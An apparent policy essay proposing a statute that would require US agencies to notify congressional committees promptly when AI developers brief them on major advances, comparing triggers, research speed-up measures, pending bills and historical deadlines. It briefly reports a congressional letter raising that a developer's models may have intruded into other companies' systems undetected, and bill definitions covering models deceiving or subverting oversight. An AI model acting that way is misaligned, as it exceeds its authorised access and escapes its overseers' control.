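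The same problem affects AI research inside companies. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that a system that a company uses only internally has no scheduled releases, so its developers can keep retraining it and connecting it to other systems without producing a new version. If the developer's research triples in speed, it may do so gradually rather than on a particular day.

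Triggering the reporting duty when the government receives information avoids much of this problem, because the drafter doesn't have to decide when an advance happened. Even if the research sped up gradually, the developer told the NSA on a particular day, in a message or meeting that someone can date.

A receipt trigger works less well when agency staff learn things by using a model or working alongside its developers, because there may be no briefing to mark the date of receipt. A law that uses this trigger also needs a second mechanism to cover such ongoing access, and a regular report is the obvious one.

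The law also still needs the criteria Patel called for. Starting the duty when an agency receives information doesn't settle which information matters, and the NSA presumably hears a great deal from AI companies that no legislator needs to know. Existing laws mostly leave this undefined. Kwon and Casper found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act call for quarterly summaries of internal use, but neither defines what change to a system requires an update between those reports. In the European Union, the companies decide what counts as a "material" change.

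### Four kinds of trigger

A drafter could base the reporting requirement on a capability threshold, a measured research speed-up, a list of government actions, or a fixed schedule. The table shows how each would work alone.

| Trigger | Research triples in speed | Weakness in encryption | Routine model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the classified cyber benchmark | No notice | Notice only if the benchmark tests for it | Notice if the model scores high enough |
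| Measured research speed-up | Notice, if the chosen measure shows it | No notice | No notice |
| Government request to pause or restrict | Notice only if the government acts | Notice once the government asks for a pause | No notice |
| Report every 90 days | Notice, up to 90 days late | Notice, up to 90 days late | Notice, up to 90 days late |

A law could require notice when a model crosses a capability threshold. The government already has a benchmark under Executive Order 14409, and an official can apply it mechanically because a model scores either above the threshold or below it. But the benchmark measures only cyber ability, not research speed, and it may also miss new mathematics, which is how the encryption weaknesses arose. The executive also sets the threshold in secret. If notice to Congress depended on it, the NSA could reduce its own duty to report by raising the threshold,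 and legislators might not know. A statute that used the benchmark would therefore need to require notice of any change to it. The threshold could also produce too many notices, because as models improve, nearly every new frontier model may cross a threshold that only a few crossed in 2026.

The most useful event to list in the law is a government request that a developer pause, delay or restrict a model or a line of research. The government knows when it has made such a request, and the request resembles the presidential decision on which the covert-action law relies. The public heard about the reported requests to pause cryptography research in December 2026. If the law had listed such requests that year, it would have required notice to the legislature by October at the latest, assuming that Anthropic's work was on hold from that month at the NSA's request.

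Some requests may soon be formal decisions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. Formal refusals are easy to list because they come with dates and paperwork. But they might also push the sensitive conversations into an earlier, informal stage, when an official only mentions that a delay would be welcome, so the list should cover advice as well as orders.

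A list of government actions still misses the day-0 message, because on day 0 the government has only listened.

**Calendar reports.** *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers report benchmark scores for their internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A drafter could set the same schedule for agencies. An agency claiming that nothing important had happened would still have to report that in writing, and someone could later check whether it was true. But if the developer's message arrived the day after a report was filed, legislators would wait almost 90 days to learn of it. In that time, research moving at three times the old speed would get almost 180 days further ahead than they would assume. Calendar reports therefore work as a backup for the other triggers,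 but not as the only trigger.

### Measuring a research speed-up

The remaining option, a measured speed-up, seems the natural fit for the day-0 case, but the available measures disagree widely about the same company, and most are easy to manipulate.

The crudest measure is code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but says this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Code output is also the easiest measure to game. A company can raise it by letting its agents write wordy code or tools that nobody needs, and lower it by counting occasional coders as contributors.

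Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to work out what the eightfold figure means for research. Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else. If coding used to take up a share *β* of the researcher's time, and code output has risen by a factor *M*, a standard economic model gives the rise in the researcher's total output as

*U* = *M*^*β*

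With *M* = 8 and *β* = ½, *U* is about 2.8. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and to around 2 if AI code is also nearly twice as wordy. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so overall research speeds up by less than the researchers do. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up is *U*^0.55 when computing power stays the same, which is about 1.8 when *U* is 2.8. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, but the exercise shows that an eightfold rise in one measure can correspond to a much smaller rise in the speed of research.

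The day-0 message is ambiguous, and its three possible meanings imply different speed-ups in research. If the developer meant that its staff now produce three times as much code, then by Kwa's method each researcher is about 1.7 times as productive and overall research is only about 1.35 times as fast. If it meant that each researcher gets three times as much done, research is about 1.8 times as fast. If it meant that research itself is three times as fast, researchers must have become more than seven times as productive.

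Researchers disagree about these conversions. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the overall pace requires researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the figure at perhaps 10, partly because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner and partly because progress also depends on the computing power used for training. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. A statute shouldn't try to set a conversion rate when estimates differ this much.

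Surveys are hardly a better measure than code. Anthropic reported that staff felt about four times as productive with one of its models, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized the company for not disclosing the question or how long people spent answering it. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that by October, employees voting with emoji in informal polls put their speed-up at about 12 times. When METR (2026) surveyed a wider group, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they knew that people tend to overrate the help they get. Kwa recalls that programmers in an earlier METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

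A company that wants a different survey result can change the wording or the people it asks. It can also miscount the answers, deliberately or by accident. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR also judged that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk.

Randomised trials, which compare the same kind of work with and without AI, are much harder to fake. But they take time, and programmers now find AI too useful to want to work without it, which distorts who takes part and which tasks they submit. METR (2026) has proposed shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. The simplest way to get around a law that requires trial results to be reported is not to run trials.

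The best public evidence comes from a benchmark index. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and found the score rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Brinsa reports that the statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8 and that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, according to Lorica. Most of the team thought, based partly on other evidence, that the pace had roughly doubled. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what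 the staff found most informative.

A developer can inflate its score on an index by training its models for the tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic's scores are inflated because it optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks. A developer can also choose which models to count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting change, but that the unreleased models rule this out. A legal test that used only public models would therefore miss much of the change. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A notice law would cover that evidence only if the company gave it to an agency.

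Anthropic's own policy has a threshold that depends on numbers like these. As Cotra describes it, the company has "dramatically accelerated" progress if overall capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are so uncertain that a company can place itself on either side of a twofold threshold without misstating anything. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's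 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it had already done so.

The second condition, that the doubling be "due to AI", is weaker still. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement tentative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy them more computing power for experiments, and that counting the added computing power separately cuts AI's share to under half. Whether or not Tadepalli is right, a lawyer could use the argument to deny that the condition was met. The trigger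 should cover a rise in research speed whatever its cause, since legislators need to know about it either way.

A statute also should not adopt a company's threshold by reference, because the company could then change what must be reported by revising its own policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose using 14 measures together because none is reliable alone. For confidential reporting to governments, they favour four: how companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert human oversight, how companies allocate their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. Data for the last two come largely from bills and accounts, which are harder to manipulate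 than survey answers. These two measures can still change for other reasons, such as the price of chips, so they belong in a regular report but would make a poor trigger.

I think the law should require notice whenever a developer tells the NSA about a large speed-up, by whatever measure the developer chose, so that the agency doesn't have to measure anything itself. Legislators can then ask what the figure means. An exaggerated figure would at worst lead to an unnecessary notice, whereas a dispute over the right measure could delay a necessary one for months.

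### The exclusion in S. 4656

Gillibrand's bill comes close to naming the day-0 secret. It would make the Defense Department require frontier developers, in its contracts with them, to report any "covered incident", and the secretary of defense would have to notify the armed services committees within days. Most of the definition of a covered incident deals with theft, tampering and security flaws, but its sixth part covers any "materially concerning model behavior", and the examples include "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems".

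A tripling of research speed probably fits, because the list names both research automation and "materially increased capability", although the developer could object that speed is a fact about the company rather than the model's behaviour.

That sixth part applies only "when such behavior was not previously disclosed to the Department". The bill defines the Department as the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, and lists the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center among the department's recipients of reports. So when the developer tells the NSA about the tripling, it has arguably disclosed the behaviour to the Department, in which case the sixth part would not apply.

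Whether this cancels the duty depends on what "previously" refers to, and the bill doesn't say. Suppose the developer notices the tripling five days before it briefs the NSA, and never files a formal report. On one reading, the behaviour became a covered incident when the developer discovered it, because it was undisclosed then, and a later briefing can't undo that. On the other, the duty depends on whether the Department already knows by the time a report is due, so the briefing removes the need for one. The first reading better fits a duty that starts on discovery, but the second is plausible enough for a company to rely on.

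An earlier briefing is more dangerous. Suppose the developer told the NSA in the spring that its agents had begun to automate some research. If the speed of research triples in the autumn, the developer can argue that it has already disclosed this behaviour and that only the degree has changed. Both readings of "previously" then favour the developer, unless a court treats a large change in degree as a new behaviour.

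The secretary must notify the committees only of covered incidents, so a voluntary private briefing that removes the contractor's duty to report could also remove the duty to tell Congress. The exclusion doesn't require the briefing to be in writing or to reach a particular official, whereas a formal report must include a list of details and go to a named under secretary. The secretary could still declare the matter a covered incident under a catch-all in the definition, but that helps only if the secretary wants Congress to know.

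The exclusion is sensibly meant to spare everyone repeated reports of what the Department already knows. A small change would keep that purpose and close the gap. The exclusion would cover only behaviour of which the secretary *has already notified the committees*, and a material increase in the extent of that behaviour would count as new.

The bill has two other flaws. The secretary's deadline runs from receipt of a report "under subsection (b)", but that subsection covers guidance, and contractors file their reports under subsection (c). A court would probably treat this as an obvious drafting error, and the deadline also runs from the Department's own discovery of an incident, but the bill should still cite the right subsection. More seriously, only companies that supply frontier models to the Department under a contract must report. A developer that briefs the NSA without selling the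 Department anything would not have to report.

### Ways round the duty

If the law covers only intelligence agencies, the easiest way to evade it is to brief another body, such as CAISI. Deeks's idea of separate statutes for the military and the intelligence agencies would make this worse, since neither statute might cover a body outside both groups. The law should define the bodies it covers by what they do with the information, not by where they are in the government. It should also cover go-betweens, such as contractors and outside evaluators, who could pass on the same information.

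An oral briefing leaves no written record, so the reporting requirement should cover information received by any means, and an official who is briefed orally should have to write a dated note. A determined official could still not write the note, but the omission would itself be a breach, and the developer may have its own record of the meeting.

Splitting is subtler and can happen without any intent to evade. If the law requires notice of a 50% rise, a developer could report five successive rises of 25%, none of which reaches the threshold, though together they roughly triple the figure. The law can prevent this by requiring the agency to compare each new figure with the last one *Congress* received, not the last one the agency received. The second rise would then require notice, because two rises of 25% compound to 56%. Splitting is harder to prevent when a developer gives its research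 speed to CAISI, its cyber results to the NSA and its computing plans to the Energy Department. Requiring officials to judge related information together helps only if one of them can see all of it.

### A model clause

The following text combines a receipt trigger with a listed event, and uses a calendar report for whatever arrives gradually:

> (a) The responsible official shall notify the committees when a covered body
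>
> (1) learns, by any means and from any source, non-public information that a reasonable official would take as evidence of a major AI advance; or
>
> (2) asks, advises or orders a developer to pause, delay, restrict or keep secret any AI research or model.
>
> (b) "Major AI advance" means
>
> (1) a capability, or a credible prospect of one, that would seriously weaken a defence on which the government or the public relies; or
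>
> (2) a rise in the speed of a developer's AI research to at least one and a half times the last figure the committees received on the same measure or, if they have received none, to at least one and a half times the speed a year earlier. A statement without a figure counts if it describes a large rise.
>
> (c) "Covered body" means any federal body that receives such information for a national-security purpose or tests AI models for national-security risks, and anyone acting for it.
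>
> (d) The official shall judge related information together, whichever covered body holds it. Only earlier notice to the committees satisfies this section, not earlier disclosure to a covered body.
>
> (e) A covered body shall keep a dated record of every briefing, including oral ones. A covered body with continuing access to an unreleased model or to a developer's research staff shall report every 90 days on what it has learned, and list each such model, even if it has learned nothing major.

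The threshold of 1.5 is a judgement. METR's staff would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up had been 1.3 or 3, so a much lower threshold would trigger notices based on noise in the estimates. A threshold of 2 would have required no notice in the summer of 2026. If Anthropic had given an agency its private estimate of just under 2, this clause would have applied, even though the estimate was below the company's own threshold.

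The duty starts on day 0, as soon as the NSA hears the word "tripled". The agency doesn't have to check the claim or decide whether the developer meant code, researchers or progress, though a useful notice would tell legislators which. The result is the same if the developer tells CAISI, mentions it informally, or told the Defense Department something similar in the spring. If the speed reaches six times the old rate on day 40, the duty starts again because that is double the last figure Congress received. But if the developer tells nobody, there is nothing to report, because the clause places no duty on developers. Covering that case would require a different kind of law.

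In the encryption episode, the developers reportedly warned the NSA before they had broken anything. If the clause required an actual break, the NSA could have waited to report. With "credible prospect" in the text, the first private warnings would have required a notice, and each request to pause would have required another. It is less clear whether the theoretical attack that Anthropic announced on 30 November would have required one. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical, so an official who had heard of it in advance could reasonably have left it for the 90-day report.

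A routine release should produce no immediate notice. Suppose a developer gives the NSA 30 days with a model that is somewhat better than the last one at everything. The model may well cross the classified benchmark, but it doesn't seriously weaken any defence, so its name just goes on the next 90-day list. The weakness of this rule is that the NSA decides what is routine. "Major", "seriously" and "reasonable official" are all loose enough to let a reluctant agency avoid reporting, as is the reasonable-person test in S. 4656. Tighter wording would either miss the next surprise or send the committees too many notices. The list at least gives committee staff the name of a model to ask about. The senators who wrote letters in 2026 got a name only when a model went offline.

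## Setting who must report, and how fast

The model clause requires a "responsible official" to report but doesn't specify which one, and it sets no deadline for urgent notices. Congress could assign the duty to the president, as the covert-action law does, or to the head of the agency that received the information. It could also require the developer to report directly to the committees.

### What each reporter knows and might hide

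It makes sense for the president to report covert actions because only the president can approve them. An AI briefing doesn't need the president's approval, so the president may hear of it late or never. If the duty to report began when the president learned of the tripling, an aide could delay it by leaving the news out of a summary.

Presidents also have political reasons to stay quiet. News that research has tripled in speed strengthens the case for regulating AI, which an administration may oppose, and news of a secret request to pause may lead people to ask who authorised it. A president mainly needs legal protection for the confidential advice of aides. A notice can keep that advice confidential by reporting only what the developer said and what the government did about it.

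The NSA's director knows what the developer told the agency and can compare it with what other developers have said. Directors already brief Congress on AI when they choose to. In the spring of 2026 General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command, briefed Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, on Anthropic's Mythos model. Warner told Politico about the briefing, according to Government Executive (2026). Warner therefore knew something about the technology before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 in June, so the senators' August letter suggests confusion about procedure more than ignorance about the model. But Rudd is known to have briefed only two senators, and probably no statute required him to.

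An agency head's strongest reason to hide a briefing from Congress is that developers talk to the agency by choice and might say less if Congress heard about it within days. The NSA has another reason, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and a director who learned of a weakness in encryption might want to exploit it before anyone repaired it. In December 2026, however, the agency told everyone to upgrade their encryption.

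The director also needs legal protection. Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets commits a crime unless the law authorises the disclosure. A statute that requires notice would authorise it, but should do so expressly and also provide that giving notice does not breach any promise of confidentiality.

The developer usually knows first, and knows the most, because it has the raw measurements and can explain what "tripled" means. But it doesn't know what its rivals have told the NSA, and it may not know everything about its own models. The Office of Representative Casar's *Oversight letter to Anthropic regarding security incidents* raised the possibility that Anthropic had failed for months to detect its models' intrusions into other companies' systems.

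Developers have reasons to hide a speed-up in AI progress from competitors and regulators, and sometimes to exaggerate it for investors. Even so, in April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings on their new cyber models to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A committee aide called this "proactive engagement". The briefings show that direct reporting to Congress is practical, but companies that report voluntarily can leave out whatever they want.

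The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, offers companies the most detailed protection. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents to the Commerce Department, but would exempt the reports from public-records laws, preserve trade-secret protection and keep the reports out of lawsuits against the developer. It would also forbid federal, state and local governments from using the information "to regulate" the developer. Moran probably meant agencies, but a company could argue that the ban also covers a legislature that writes a bill after reading a report. Adding a sentence that exempts legislation would resolve the ambiguity.

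A developer that went to Congress against an agency's wishes would need protection from the government, which is both a customer and a regulator. The danger is realistic. Anthropic and the Defense Department spent much of 2026 in court over the department's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) took that dispute as a starting point.

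On balance, the agency head should have the duty to report, because the duty begins when the agency receives the information. The developer should be free to give the committees whatever it gave the agency, which would make it harder for the agency to understate what it learned. The president should report only the pauses that the White House requests. Requiring developers to report directly would cover a company that briefs no agency, but the committees would then have to run a secure office to receive technical reports from the whole industry.

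### The deadlines Congress and the states already use

Several laws and bills set deadlines for reporting comparable news. The table includes military deadlines that the Congressional Research Service collected in 2023. The defense committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. A special access program is a secret program with tighter limits on access than ordinary classification imposes.

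| Law or bill | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Covert-action law | President to the intelligence committees, or to the Gang of Eight | Before the action begins |
| War Powers Resolution | President to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | 48 hours after sending forces into hostilities |
| Sensitive military cyber operations (10 U.S.C. 395) | Secretary of defense to the defense committees | 48 hours after the operation |
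| New special access programs (10 U.S.C. 119) | Defense Department to the defense committees | 30 days before the program starts |
| Other significant intelligence activities (2017 directive) | Agency head to the intelligence committees | 14 days after deciding that the activity is reportable |
| S. 4656 (bill), first use of a category of high-consequence AI | Secretary of defense to the armed services committees | 15 days before, or 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances |
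| S. 4656 (bill), theft, foreign spying or tampering | Contractor to an under secretary of defense | 72 hours |
| S. 4656 (bill), security flaws or concerning model behavior | Contractor to an under secretary of defense | 7 days |
| S. 4656 (bill), any covered incident | Secretary of defense to the armed services committees | 7 days after a report or the department's own discovery |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developer to the secretary of commerce | 7 days |
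| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Secretary of commerce to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs | 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or under way, otherwise 30 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | The same office to the legislature and the governor | Yearly, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer to the state government | 72 hours |
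| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same under secretary to Congress and the president | Yearly, starting by 1 January 2028 |

Every deadline that falls before an event applies to something the government controls, such as an operation, a program or a deployment. Even then, the Congressional Research Service observes that the military doesn't typically give prior notice of sensitive operations that support a larger campaign, and that the common rule is notice within 48 hours afterwards. The NSA doesn't control when a developer calls, so a rule for AI briefings has to resemble the military's after-the-event deadlines more than those in the covert-action law.

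The AI measures tend to set tighter deadlines for companies than for officials. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An earlier draft bill had allowed developers 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so the sponsors evidently thought speed mattered. But Congress would receive only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, so legislators could wait about a year for a summary of an incident.

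California's law has a similar gap. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, but SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires them to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security when they do so. The only report the legislature must receive is a yearly one, starting in 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information. S. 4656 instead sets equal deadlines for the two stages, giving the contractor seven days to report concerning behavior and the secretary seven days to pass the report on.

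A short deadline also achieves little if nobody agrees on when it starts. In 2022, Congress passed a law meant to make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. Four years later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) said "we have yet to reach a settled definition" of a reportable incident. The institute expected the same problem with "critical safety incident" in AI bills. Starting the clock on receipt of the information avoids part of this problem, although officials can still argue over whether the news was major.

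### Counting from day 0

Suppose the developer has a contract to supply models to the Defense Department, and it notices the tripling and tells the NSA on the same day, day 0.

Under S. 4656, the developer has until day 7 to report to the under secretary for research and engineering, and the secretary then has until day 14 to notify the armed services committees. The secretary's seven days can also run from the department's own discovery, so if what the NSA hears counts as a discovery, the committees should have the news by day 7. But the bill excludes behavior already disclosed to the department, which might mean that no notice is due at all.

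Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would get the news by day 7. Congressional leaders would get it by day 9 if the secretary saw an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and otherwise by day 37. But two details could prevent this. First, the bill covers evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially speed up AI research. The developer in this case has presumably told its agents to do the research, so its lawyers could argue that the bill doesn't apply. Second, the 30-day deadline applies to reports "under paragraph (2)", which in that part of the bill means supplemental reports. Read literally, the bill sets no deadline for telling Congress about a first report of a speed-up with no imminent danger. This looks like a drafting mistake, and the sponsor should correct it.

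The FRONTIER Act provides no route to Congress for the day-0 news. It defines a critical safety incident as unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, or certain kinds of deception by a model. Faster research does not fit this definition. A large developer would have to send the under secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another agreed schedule, and this summary might mention the speed-up. But the yearly report to Congress covers only critical safety incidents. The bill has been with two House committees since 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

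For comparison, the next table adds the existing directive and a simple rule that gives the agency head 72 hours. The last column uses the earlier formula to calculate how much extra research a legislator would be unaware of when research runs three times as fast, measured in days at the old pace.

| Design | Calculation | Congress hears by | Extra research missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head reports within 72 hours | 3 | Day 3 | 6 days |
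| S. 4656, if the NSA's knowledge counts as discovery | 7 | Day 7 | 14 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, imminent or ongoing harm | 7 + 2 | Day 9 | 18 days |
| S. 4656, through the contractor | 7 + 7 | Day 14 | 28 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, other cases | 7 + 30 | Day 37 | 74 days |
| 2017 directive, if the NSA takes 30 days to decide | 30 + 14 | Day 44 | 88 days |
| FRONTIER Act | No route | No date | No limit |

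If the developer sent its message at the start of the 30-day pre-release window under Executive Order 14409, S. 4656 would give legislators at least 16 days to ask questions before the model was released to others. Under the 30-day branch of Moran's bill, legislators might not hear until a week after the window closed.

Every design with a deadline would have informed Congress in less time than the 10 to 23 weeks of public silence in the cryptography episode. The slowest, at 44 days, would have done so by early November. The committees may have heard informally before then, but any of these rules would have produced a dated notice proving that they had been told.

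Having a deadline matters more than whether it falls on day 3 or day 14, since committees seldom do much in eleven days. The extra speed is useful mainly when a vote on an AI bill is close or when the agency is about to ask for a pause, but early news is often vague. In December 2026, neither the government nor the companies identified the affected encryption standards or disclosed whether the discoveries broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that dire speculation spread in the absence of these details. A committee that received one alarming sentence on day 3 might react similarly. It would be better to require a short first notice, marked as unverified, and a fuller report later.

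### Iran-Contra and the word "timely"

The best-known test of an open-ended deadline began in 1985, when the Reagan administration was secretly selling weapons to Iran, partly to free American hostages in Lebanon. That November, the CIA helped move a shipment of missiles without a presidential finding authorizing it. President Reagan tried to approve the shipment after the fact by signing a finding on 5 December. On 17 January 1986 he signed another, which ordered the CIA's director not to report the finding to Congress "until I otherwise direct".

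The law at the time required the president to inform the committees "in a timely fashion" if he had not told them in advance. He still hadn't told them more than nine months later, when a Lebanese magazine, *Ash-Shiraa*, revealed the sales on 3 November. The CIA's director, William Casey, testified to the intelligence committees on 21 November, 308 days after the January finding. Four days later the attorney general announced that some of the profits had gone to the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had barred the intelligence agencies from funding. The Justice Department's opinion that the president could wait as long as secrecy required is dated 17 December, after the sales had become public.

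A congressional investigation recommended in 1987 that notice never come more than 48 hours after a finding. The Senate passed a bill with that limit the next year, but the House never voted on it. Congress eventually settled for the first President Bush's promise of notice within "a few days" and kept the word "timely" in the 1991 law.

A 48-hour rule might not have stopped the people involved, some of whom destroyed documents and misled Congress. But under that rule the January finding would have been overdue on 19 January. Anyone inside the government who knew about it could have seen that the law was being broken, and the Justice Department could not have defended the delay by interpreting one word. With AI, a vague deadline can also do damage when officials act in good faith. In the day-0 case, an official who sincerely thinks that three months is timely would leave legislators 180 days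 of research behind.

Recent failures have also tended to occur where the law set no firm date. In February 2026 Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, about a whistleblower's urgent complaint. According to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), the complaint had taken more than nine months to reach Congress, and the administration was still withholding the underlying intelligence report. They blamed delays in Gabbard's office, which denied wrongdoing. The whistleblower law gives a director seven days to forward a complaint that the inspector general has found credible. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the whistleblower may go to the committees directly, but must first get the director's instructions on how to do so securely, and the law sets no deadline for those instructions.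 Warner and Himes said the whistleblower was still waiting for required guidance.

Military operations followed a similar pattern. Republican leaders in Congress got advance notice of the US bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Warner and Himes did not. In January 2026 the administration told Congress of the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, only once it was under way, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that earlier notice would have endangered the mission. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", which lets them judge when consultation is possible. Its fixed 48-hour deadline for a written report worked better in the Iranian case, where President Trump met it.

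No comparable failure over an AI briefing appears to be on record, but this is weak reassurance because no law sets a deadline for such briefings.

### The constitutional objection to prior notice

Presidents of both parties have maintained that Congress can't always require them to give notice before they act. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives him the lead in diplomacy. On this view, requiring notice before an operation can begin interferes with both roles, because one leak could end the operation or kill the people on it. The usual example is January 1980, when the CIA and Canada smuggled six American diplomats out of Tehran and President Carter told Congress only afterwards. Those who cite it argue that telling even eight legislators beforehand would have increased the risk without giving Congress anything it could use.

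The reply is that the Constitution lets Congress decide how the government spends money and how it raises and governs its armed forces, and legislators can't do either sensibly if they don't know what the government is doing. In 1927 the Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* that the power to obtain information is part of the power to legislate. In the steel-seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress, as a president who ignored a notice law would. In 2015 the Court declined to conclude that an older phrase calling the president the "sole organ" of foreign relations freed the executive from ordinary checks by Congress. None of these cases was about covert action, but together they make it hard to defend an absolute presidential right to withhold information from Congress. A notice law also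 wouldn't let Congress veto the president's decisions.

The strongest form of the objection mostly doesn't apply to AI briefings, because notice given after a message doesn't delay the message. It would apply if Congress required notice *before* the NSA asked a developer to pause. An agency that learns on a Friday night that a model can break a widely used code should be able to call the company immediately. Requiring notice within 48 hours of the request would be nearly as useful to legislators and would avoid the objection.

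The executive's remaining objection would be that the president controls access to classified information. The Supreme Court gave this objection some support in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), where it traced that control mainly to the president's constitutional role. But the case concerned whether a board could review the denial of a security clearance, and the Court said judges were reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which a notice statute would do.

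In practice, both branches often avoid a court ruling. Presidents describe their War Powers reports as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution, rather than "pursuant to" it, to comply without conceding that they must. A president could treat AI notices the same way, and Congress would lose little.

### Completing the model clause

These paragraphs would add a reporter and deadlines to the model clause:

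> (f) The responsible official is the head of the covered body that received the information or made the request. If the president or White House staff made the request, the responsible official is the president. If several bodies received the information, each has the duty until one of them has notified the committees.
>
> (g) The official shall send, by secure means,
>
> (1) a first notice within 48 hours of a request to a developer, or within 72 hours after anyone in the covered body receives other reportable information; and
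>
> (2) a full written report within 14 days of the same event.
>
> (h) The first notice shall separate what the developer said from what the covered body has confirmed.
>
> (i) The president may delay a first notice by up to seven days, but shall tell the committees within the original deadline that a notice is due and why it is delayed.
>
> (j) A notice is a lawful disclosure and does not breach any agreement with a developer. A developer may give the committees anything it has given a covered body, and no agency may ask it not to or penalise it for doing so.

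In the day-0 case, the committees receive the first notice by day 3 and the full report by day 14. If the NSA asks for a pause on day 10, the committees hear of it by day 12. The 72 hours start when any employee hears the news, which closes the gap in the 2017 directive. A large agency will therefore have to get news from an analyst to the director's office even over a weekend, and some agencies will miss the deadline by accident at first.

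Paragraph (i) concedes something to the constitutional objection. Seven days is a generous reading of Bush's "few days". A president who wanted longer would have to claim a constitutional power to break a deadline whose date the committees already know.

The weak point of a three-day deadline is that developers might tell agencies less if they expected Congress to hear so soon, and nobody knows how many would. OpenAI and Anthropic have briefed House staff, which suggests that the largest companies don't object in principle to Congress being informed. But they chose when to give those briefings, and a company with embarrassing news might keep it to itself.

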